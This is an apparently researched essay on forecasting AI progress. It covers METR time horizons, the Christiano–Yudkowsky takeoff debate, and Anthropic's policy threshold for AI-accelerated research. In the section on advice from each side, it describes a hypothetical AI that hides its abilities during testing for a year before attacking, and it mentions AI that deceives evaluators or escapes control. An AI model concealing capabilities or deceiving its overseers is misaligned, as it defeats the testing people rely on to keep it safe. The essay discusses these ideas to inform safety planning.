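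The companies' own documents support the general point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents speed up research but perform unevenly. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts of the research are being automated, but people remain involved.

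The size of the gap also depends a lot on the choice of 80% as the success threshold. The 46% success rate and the 12-minute 80% horizon together suggest that OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times as long. In the example of METR's curve above, the 50% horizon is only four times the 80% horizon. If the benchmark behaves like that example, the gap for the same models shrinks from a factor of 33 at 80% success to about 12 at 50%.

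Critics told Naam that some real tasks may be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks a file or permission it needs. Suppose 15% of tasks of every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With the example curve, that cuts its 80% horizon by three quarters but its 50% horizon by only 30%. A good part of Naam's gap could therefore come from impossible tasks and have little to do with the agents' ability.

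A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain why the gap is growing, because it would leave the growth rate unchanged, and OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Researchers may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Four months is also a short period. Critics also suggested that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check the claim about Anthropic because the company redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

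METR agrees with Naam about the kind of task it measures, describing its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. If horizons on an employer's tasks followed the same trend but were 1/33 as long, they would be about five doublings behind, or 22 months at the rate since 2023. The employer could still use METR's trend to estimate how fast horizons will grow, but would have to test agents on its own work to find the starting point.

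### Steady improvement that looks like a jump

A useful ability can appear suddenly even if the skills behind it improve smoothly. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p^50. When p rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.5% to about 60%.

In the next table, each row has half the error rate of the row above. The last column gives the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing, which is ln 2 / −ln p.

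| Errors per step | Success on the 50-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 |
| 0.63% | 73% | 111 |

Performance on the 50-step task barely changes at first and then rises rapidly, while the length of the longest task the agent can manage doubles steadily, as on METR's chart. The model is crude, since real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, but METR's explanation of the trend is similar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

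The same arithmetic lay behind an earlier dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models' results. On arithmetic problems, for example, accuracy stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

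Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. A test that requires every digit of a sum to be correct gives no credit for getting most of them right. When they scored the same answers by their closeness to the correct one, the models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

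Later work found that scoring did not explain every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues showed that some jumps are still predictable. They gave small models extra training on the task, which made the improvement appear earlier and in some cases let them forecast it for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

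For a planner, the strict score is often the right one. A bank can't use a payment system that gets nine digits out of ten right, so for the bank, the ability to make payments arrives suddenly. But the bank can get some warning by also recording how often each step succeeds. In the table, an agent that completes 8% of its tasks looks useless, but halving its per-step error rate twice would let it complete more than half of them.

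The time horizon might itself jump for a similar reason. Cotra points out that few projects are year-long tasks in the sense that fixing a bug is an hour-long task. Most large software projects consist of smaller pieces that a team can divide up. If agents could reliably do 80-hour pieces and divide up the work themselves, they might be able to work on projects of any size, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that can be done without knowledge of the wider project could take two months.

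Lewis (2026) goes further and argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has an even scale. If so, nobody can settle whether AI in general is advancing smoothly, though a planner can still ask whether it is advancing smoothly on the task that matters to them.

### A seven-month surprise in computer security

In April 2026, AI's hacking ability was far enough ahead of its trend to change several organisations' plans. Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first.

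That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was also much better in practice at finding flaws. AI Impacts would not have counted this as a jump, since it looked for gains of ten years or more. METR's general measure showed little sign of a jump either. The trend from Opus 4.5 implied a horizon of about 11 hours by April, well inside the interval for the early version of Mythos Preview.

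Seven months matters more to an organisation that updates its software less often. Suppose the makers of its programs publish ten important security fixes a month. An organisation that installs them monthly is missing five on average and ten at most, while one that installs them yearly is missing 60 on average and 120 at most. If attackers become more capable seven months earlier than expected, both organisations face them for seven extra months, but the yearly updater does so with twelve times as many known weaknesses on average.

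The monthly updater would install seven rounds of fixes in that time without forecasting anything. The yearly updater would have about a 42% chance of installing none. If it had relied on the trend and scheduled its update for just before November, when it expected attackers to reach this level, it would have been exposed for almost the whole seven months.

Restricting the model gave defenders some of that time back. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In the roughly two months before that release, an organisation that updated monthly could update twice, while one that updated yearly had only about a one in six chance of updating at all. An organisation that started moving from yearly to monthly updates in April, and needed six months to do it, could have finished before November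 but not before the June release.

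## The dispute over sudden AI progress

Some researchers think that much more capable AI will arrive with no useful warning. The two best-known positions in the dispute belong to Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on keeping advanced AI under human control. Christiano (2018) argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in September 2021, then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. The research institute MIRI (2021), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that AI will eventually improve extremely fast, but disagree about what will happen before then.

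### Slightly worse versions

Christiano expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3% to 4% at the time of the debate. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, and that a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would have almost as much impact. AI should therefore transform the economy before it becomes overwhelming. He thinks history supports this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

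Yudkowsky rejects the second step. He argues that a product with 95% of the necessary ideas often has far less than 10% of the impact. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first airplane were not just versions of it that flew 80% slower.

Economic pressure can smooth out the jumps at some of these thresholds. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but far more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump. The atomic bomb fits this pattern, since it was vastly more powerful for its weight but not clearly better value for money. But the argument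 works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is and that they can reach it.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI could cross such a threshold by surprise is human evolution. Fairly few genetic changes separate humans from their ape ancestors, yet brains that evolved for making stone tools and outwitting rivals also let humans build nuclear power stations. He concludes that a small change to a mind can add many abilities at once, and that AI developers might make such a change by accident.

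Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could leave large improvements in those abilities unmade. AI companies want useful systems and would make such improvements as soon as they could. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but few companies make that mistake. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge, and less to individual intelligence.

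Yudkowsky accepts that AI developers have different aims from evolution, but rightly points out that this doesn't make such a design impossible. Still, one example isn't enough to tell how likely developers are to find it. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticises Christiano's reply but moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

Evolution is an even poorer guide to timing. Alexander matches 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955, a comparison he calls forced. On that scale, the seven million years between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans correspond to about one year. The past 10,000 years, in which people went from slowly improving their own thinking to building AI, correspond to about half a day.

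### Chain reactions

AI that helps develop better AI could also speed up progress. Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at this before it is good at it, which would give people time to notice. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to nuclear reactors, in which the reaction depends on the average number of further fissions each fission causes.

Suppose two reactors each start with a million fissions. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, there are about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each causes 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A 0.2% difference in how many fissions each one causes changes the final number by a factor of nearly 500 million.

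However, just above the threshold, each generation of fissions is only 0.1% larger than the last, so the number of fissions takes 693 generations to double. In a reactor this is quick, because a generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took a month and brought the same gain, doubling would take 58 years. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to sudden growth only if each round of improvement is quick or brings a large gain. AI Impacts also notes that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else, so Yudkowsky needs a specific reason to expect this one to be different.

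### How concentrated innovations are

The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about much the same question in 2008. As Alexander recounts, Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people made separate inventions over decades and each helped with the next. In this view, no single innovation puts its owner far ahead of everyone else.

The lead a company can gain from one innovation depends on how much of the total progress that innovation accounts for. Suppose AI becomes 1,000 times as useful through 100 improvements, each multiplying its usefulness by the same factor. A company that keeps one of them secret has a 7% lead. With ten equal improvements, the lead is twofold. If the secret improvement accounts for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, the lead is about 32-fold.

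Christiano believes that competition keeps these leads small. He attributes the rapid progress of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, to the arrival of a large company, DeepMind, in a field of small teams and individual programmers. He expects that once an industry has spent trillions of dollars on research, the companies in it will already have made the easy improvements. He would be less confident in this if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

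Yudkowsky thinks this assumes that investors know which approaches are worth funding. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor ran projects that were small compared with the huge transport and military industries. Similarly, one company might spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. A planner should therefore ask how much rivals are spending on the same approach, rather than on AI in general.

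### AI Impacts' review

AI Impacts examined eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of human-level AI. It found none convincing, but considers the question open. Besides the arguments about evolution, feedback and thresholds, it considered these:

| Argument for a jump | Main counterargument |
|---|---|
| Small differences in brain size seem to matter a lot, so more hardware could make AI much better | If hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it |
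| Intelligence may depend on one simple idea | People have invented many simple things, and few caused jumps |
| Training takes far more compute than running a model, so its owner could quickly run a huge number of copies | They would replace many copies of a slightly worse model |
| A new kind of technology can start at a high level | If the level mattered, a broader measure such as profit would usually jump too |
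| AlphaZero, which mastered several board games, may have been a jump | One jump among many advances is weak evidence, and few people may have been trying to do this |
| AI that can replace a worker must match all the worker's skills, so it will far exceed some of them | Workers can use AI for its strongest skills before it can replace them |
| AI could suddenly become valuable when it overtakes people | People's abilities vary widely, and AI overtakes them at different times in different tasks |

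Most of these counterarguments assume that jumps are rare and that a slightly worse system already exists. If those assumptions are wrong for advanced AI, many of the counterarguments fail together, so the review's long list is less reassuring than the same number of independent arguments would be.

AI Impacts also leaves out measures that start from zero when it estimates how rare jumps are. Several of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, such as the first powered flight, partly involve such measures. The group replies that an important invention would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure. But Yudkowsky expects the dangerous system to be a prototype, and a prototype that nobody has sold would not yet affect a broader measure such as profits.

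### What has happened since 2021

Most events since the debate fit both views, because Christiano and Yudkowsky expect similar developments until shortly before AI becomes overwhelming. For example, Christiano correctly predicted that coding assistants would gradually become good enough to speed up programming a great deal. This also fits Yudkowsky's view, since he expected useful systems to come before dangerous ones.

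Christiano guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would quickly reach somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Even from $10 million, five doublings would give only $320 million. Anthropic alone would have exceeded that by the third quarter of 2026 if even half a percent of its annualised revenue came from programming. The guess therefore looks much too low as a forecast for AI programming tools in general. But this counts more against his estimate of speed than against smooth progress, since Anthropic's growth had been fairly steady until 2026. The outcome does little to support Yudkowsky either, because he said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him.

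Christiano expected research spending on AI and its hardware to reach perhaps trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said his own model more or less ruled out. Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed roughly $2.3 trillion, which suggests that Christiano was closer on investment, although not all of that money is for research.

The two men managed to agree on one formal test. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the chance that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 as below 8% for Christiano and above 16% for Yudkowsky. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in 2025, just enough for gold. Commenters disagreed about whether this met the bet's exact terms.

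If AI did succeed, Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. A reader who had thought Christiano twice as likely to be right overall would now think them equally likely to be right. If AI had failed, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10%. He later said that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little, because the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve.

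The bet mainly tested how fast AI would improve, because AI that improved quickly but smoothly would also have won gold. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner.

The two also interpret older events differently. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 as surprises for people who expect smooth progress. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in a follow-up discussion, and Christiano considers it a smaller jump than Yudkowsky does. More recently, the steady exponential growth in METR's time horizons fits Christiano's view better, while AI's early success with famous mathematical problems looks more like what Yudkowsky expected. Christiano's chosen test is still undecided because AI has not yet had a large effect on world output.

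### The advice each side gives

Alexander explains what each view means in practice. If change is gradual, people will see the danger coming. They can test AI that is slightly weaker than humans, correct their methods and persuade governments to act. Many companies and countries will have similar systems, so politics and competition will largely determine the outcome. If change is sudden, most people will still think transformative AI is decades away when it arrives. Researchers must prepare their safety methods without a trial run, and the first developer may control what happens next.

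Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that assumptions about continuity also determine which research seems worth doing. If there is a sharp boundary, AI below it is harmless but can't help much with safety, and AI above it could help but is already dangerous. Safety methods that worked below the boundary may fail above it. If progress is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as AI that tries to deceive people but does it badly. Developers could test each new model for deception and slow down or stop when the results got worse. They could also use AI they already trusted to help make its successor safe.

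Kulveit warns that even if AI advances smoothly, people might make each system safe and still lose control of a world run by many of them. Smooth progress could also make today's political plans obsolete, because AI would change politics and daily life before it reached its most dangerous level.

Testing weaker systems also works only if the AI shows its abilities. Alexander describes an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon, so its best strategy is to hide its abilities for a year. Its intelligence would grow smoothly, but people would see nothing unusual until the attack.

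People can also doubt that warnings will lead to action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even well into the Covid pandemic, governments had not rushed to build more vaccine factories. Someone who shares this doubt has a reason to prepare early even if AI improves gradually.

Believing in smooth progress can lead to advice that sounds reckless, such as developing advanced AI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that this could be safer because an early start makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely. It also argues that time during the takeoff is more useful than time before it, since researchers can learn from the new systems. But an early start is certain to reduce preparation time, and the slower takeoff may not happen.

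A planner doesn't have to be sure which view is right. According to Alexander, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Suppose a funder can pay for either experiments on weaker AI or theoretical work in advance. The experiments would cut the risk of disaster by six percentage points if change is gradual and not at all if it is sudden. The theory would cut it by three points in both cases. At Christiano's odds, the experiments cut the risk by four points on average and the theory by three. The theory is the better choice only if the chance of sudden change is above 50%, so two people who put that chance at 10% and 40% can agree to fund the experiments.

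### Smooth progress that leaves no time

Smooth progress can still be very fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes much more capable than people within another year.

Suppose a government starts to respond when AI can do 20% of jobs and must finish before AI greatly surpasses people. The table compares Davidson's four years with a smooth six-month rise and a jump without warning.

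| Time needed to respond | Smooth over four years | Smooth over six months | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | in time | in time | a month late |
| One year | in time | six months late | a year late |
| Five years | a year late | four and a half years late | five years late |

A smooth rise helps a government only if it can respond in less time than the rise takes. A government that needs a year to respond gets no practical benefit from the smoothness of the six-month rise, and one that needs five years has to start before the warning on all three paths.

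Even on Christiano's view, there would be little time to act near the end. In the debate, he described AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole, and suggested that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If every later doubling also took half as long as the last, all of them would fit into twelve months. By the time research was eight times as fast, only three of those months would be left. Shortages of chips or data might stop this acceleration, but a regulator that needs a year to act couldn't safely wait for the second doubling.

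Technology can advance faster than institutions adapt even if AI never improves itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce about a century of technological progress in a decade without self-improvement. At a steady pace, that would be ten years of progress each year. By AI Impacts' measure, the first year would be nine years ahead of the old trend, so a yearly record might never show a ten-year jump. But a law that took five years to pass would still come after fifty years' worth of progress.

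### Plans for either forecast

Some plans are meant to depend as little as possible on how AI develops. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive.

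In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) had earlier looked for policies that people with very different forecasts could support. They want governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, make developers disclose more, and require independent audits. They also want governments to get better at tracking AI, prevent it from improving itself unmonitored, and help its benefits spread.

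These policies cost money even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an electricity company could save $10 million a year by letting AI run its grid, and a serious failure would cost $1 billion. Keeping people in charge is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a failure by more than one percentage point. The company needs an estimate of the risk, which may change with every new model, but it doesn't need to know whether AI will advance smoothly or in jumps.

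Pauses in progress can disrupt policy too. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns that if AI stops improving for a while, politicians may lose interest in safety and distrust people who predicted rapid progress. Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper and businesses would connect AI to more of their systems. When progress resumed, it could be faster and affect more people.

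Cheaper chips alone would take a long time to have a dramatic effect. Leicht imagines language models arriving when computing power is 100 times as cost-effective. Epoch AI estimates that cost-effectiveness improves 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gain would take about 15 years, and a two-year pause would bring only a 1.8-fold gain. Wider use of AI could matter more, since a new model could reach millions of businesses almost immediately through software they already had.

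Leicht advises governments to hire experts and give them the tools and access to follow AI's development, instead of writing rules around one forecast. The plateau he worried about didn't come, and by Epoch AI's measure, progress had already sped up a few months before he wrote. A government that followed his advice would have been better prepared for the speedup too. But expert teams take years to build, so this plan also has to start early.

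Resilience works only if people survive the first disaster and can learn from it. Backup systems and trained inspectors could limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would do little in the future Yudkowsky considers most likely, in which the first AI to get out of control kills everyone. Preventing that would require a rule that is already in force. If the rule bans AI from improving itself unmonitored, someone has to decide how to measure the improvement and how fast is too fast.

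## Anthropic's rule for faster AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI, sets a limit of this kind. The version in force since July treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a sign that AI may have begun to improve itself. Such a plan doesn't require predicting when the trend will break, but someone has to notice the break in time to act.

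### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The second condition requires the company to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, compared both with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research and with the rate it would expect without AI's help. A sustained period means at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

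Doubling the rate of progress squares the gain made in a year. In the policy's example, training compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, two such increases happen in a year, which is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

The rule depends only on the overall speed of progress. In July Anthropic decided not to count cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors hold progress to its old rate. If AI tripled the speed of progress while a chip shortage halved it, progress would be 1.5 times as fast as before, which is below the threshold. As soon as the shortage ended, progress would be three times as fast as before.

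### What Anthropic must do

At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious research on security, complete logs of critical AI development work, and systematic tests for dangerous behaviour in the models. Anthropic must also become better than outside bounty hunters at breaking its own safeguards, and report publicly on all of this. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, without waiting for the threshold.

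The firmest requirement is outside review, which applies if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the danger. At least one outside reviewer must then see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It must also delay if all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment applies in a close race against competitors with weak safety measures.

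Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026. The company had promised to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said such a promise made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Earlier versions also used growth in compute to decide when to test. From October 2024, Anthropic had to assess its models fully whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown fourfold. It also had to assess them once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take 3.8 months, so the tests would have become more frequent even if nobody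 had recognised the acceleration. Risk reports now come every three to six months however fast progress is, although Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them,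 and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
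| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumptions about task difficulty has a larger effect, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

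METR also relied on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which the company said could help other developers go faster. The redactions make AI's share of the acceleration especially hard to check. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

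The unreleased models help show whether progress jumped once or its rate changed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. The newer unreleased models fit a steeper line better than a single step.

The result also depends on which earlier period METR uses for comparison. The policy refers to the fastest sustained period, but METR's includes a stretch that was slow for Anthropic. If the fastest three generations improved 20% faster than the average METR used, its estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. However, AI may already have been speeding up research during METR's comparison period. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, code output per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running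 code itself. If AI had already made progress 20% faster in the comparison period, the increase over unaided research would be about 2.3 times.

### Anthropic's changing assessment

In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa, the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

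Anthropic's evidence had also become less informative. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for relying on a small staff survey and overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

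On 2 November Anthropic amended its share-offering filing to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

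The distinction affects what Anthropic has to do, because outside review is compulsory only for reports on models that have crossed the threshold. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement therefore doesn't seem to require an outside review for Mythos 5.2.

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the first amended filing also stated that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight. The company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control, but it still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

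### From double speed to a forecast for 2027

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. In the policy's example, compute triples in a year. If that doesn't change, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81-fold gain, which is 27-fold, or three threefold gains in one year instead of one. Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast. In a simple model that Cotra uses,

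speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(researchers' labour × compute for experiments)

so with the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speedup of about 12 times in their own work. But they did so by voting with emoji in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

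The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup due to AI alone at 1.7 times. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. A speedup that large came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before the update, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given it a chance of under 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

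The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had previously given even odds that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. The table shows four of the methods behind the new forecast.

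| Method | Date | Includes further acceleration from automation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | no |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 | no |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 | no |
| Keep only the runs of a detailed model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | yes |

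The similar dates are weaker evidence than they look, because the methods share much of their data. The earliest date comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, so the model may also be wrong in ways that discarding the other runs would not correct. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why their model had not predicted the acceleration.

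Three of the four methods depend only on recent trends continuing. Forecasts of superintelligence within about a year also require the acceleration to compound. METR's data show one rate before October 2025 and a faster one afterwards, and progress could continue at that second rate without accelerating further.

Diminishing returns could even slow progress down. Suppose research effort used to double every year, just enough to keep algorithms improving steadily as new ideas became harder to find. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, the effort has to double three times a year, an eightfold increase. If hiring and new chips still provide one of those doublings, AI has to provide the other two, so its contribution must grow fourfold a year to prevent a slowdown, and faster than that for progress to accelerate.

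A shortage of compute for experiments could also limit the speed, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, not from work that needs judgment.

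### How long a change takes to notice

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by one point a month, with a typical error of two points in each measurement. A planner raises the alarm when a measurement is at least four points, or twice the typical error, above this trend. If the index starts rising by two points a month, it takes four months to get four points above the old trend. The table compares this with a single four-point jump, after which the index goes back to rising by one point a month.

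| Months since the change | Old trend | Doubled slope | Chance of an alarm | Single jump | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 104 | 16% | 106 | 50% |
| 4 | 104 | 108 | 50% | 108 | 50% |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 84% | 110 | 50% |
| 8 | 108 | 116 | 98% | 112 | 50% |

In month four the index is at 108 on both paths, so one measurement can't distinguish them. They don't differ by four points until month eight.

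Measuring every month and fitting a line through the results hardly shortens the delay. The estimated change in slope is still slightly less than twice its error after three months, and exceeds it in the fourth. This also assumes that the planner knows the old trend exactly. If the planner thinks the old rate was 1.2 points a month, the gap seems to grow by only 0.8 points a month and takes five months to reach four points.

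Anthropic's delay may have been about as long. METR thinks the mid-July models may have crossed the threshold, nearly four months before the announcement on 10 November. At double speed, four months bring as much progress as about eight months did before. The delay could have been longer if the policy had not let Anthropic act on what it expected from future models.

### Jumps and slow responses

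A rule about the rate of progress works better for a lasting change in speed than for a single jump. Suppose the index normally rises 12 points a year but rises 24 this year. If it rose steadily by two points a month, planners should probably expect another 24 points next year. If it rose by one point a month and jumped 12 points in June, they should probably expect 12. Only the steady rise suggests that research has become faster. The policy is meant to exclude one-off jumps through a test of whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration, but this is hard to judge until several months after a jump.

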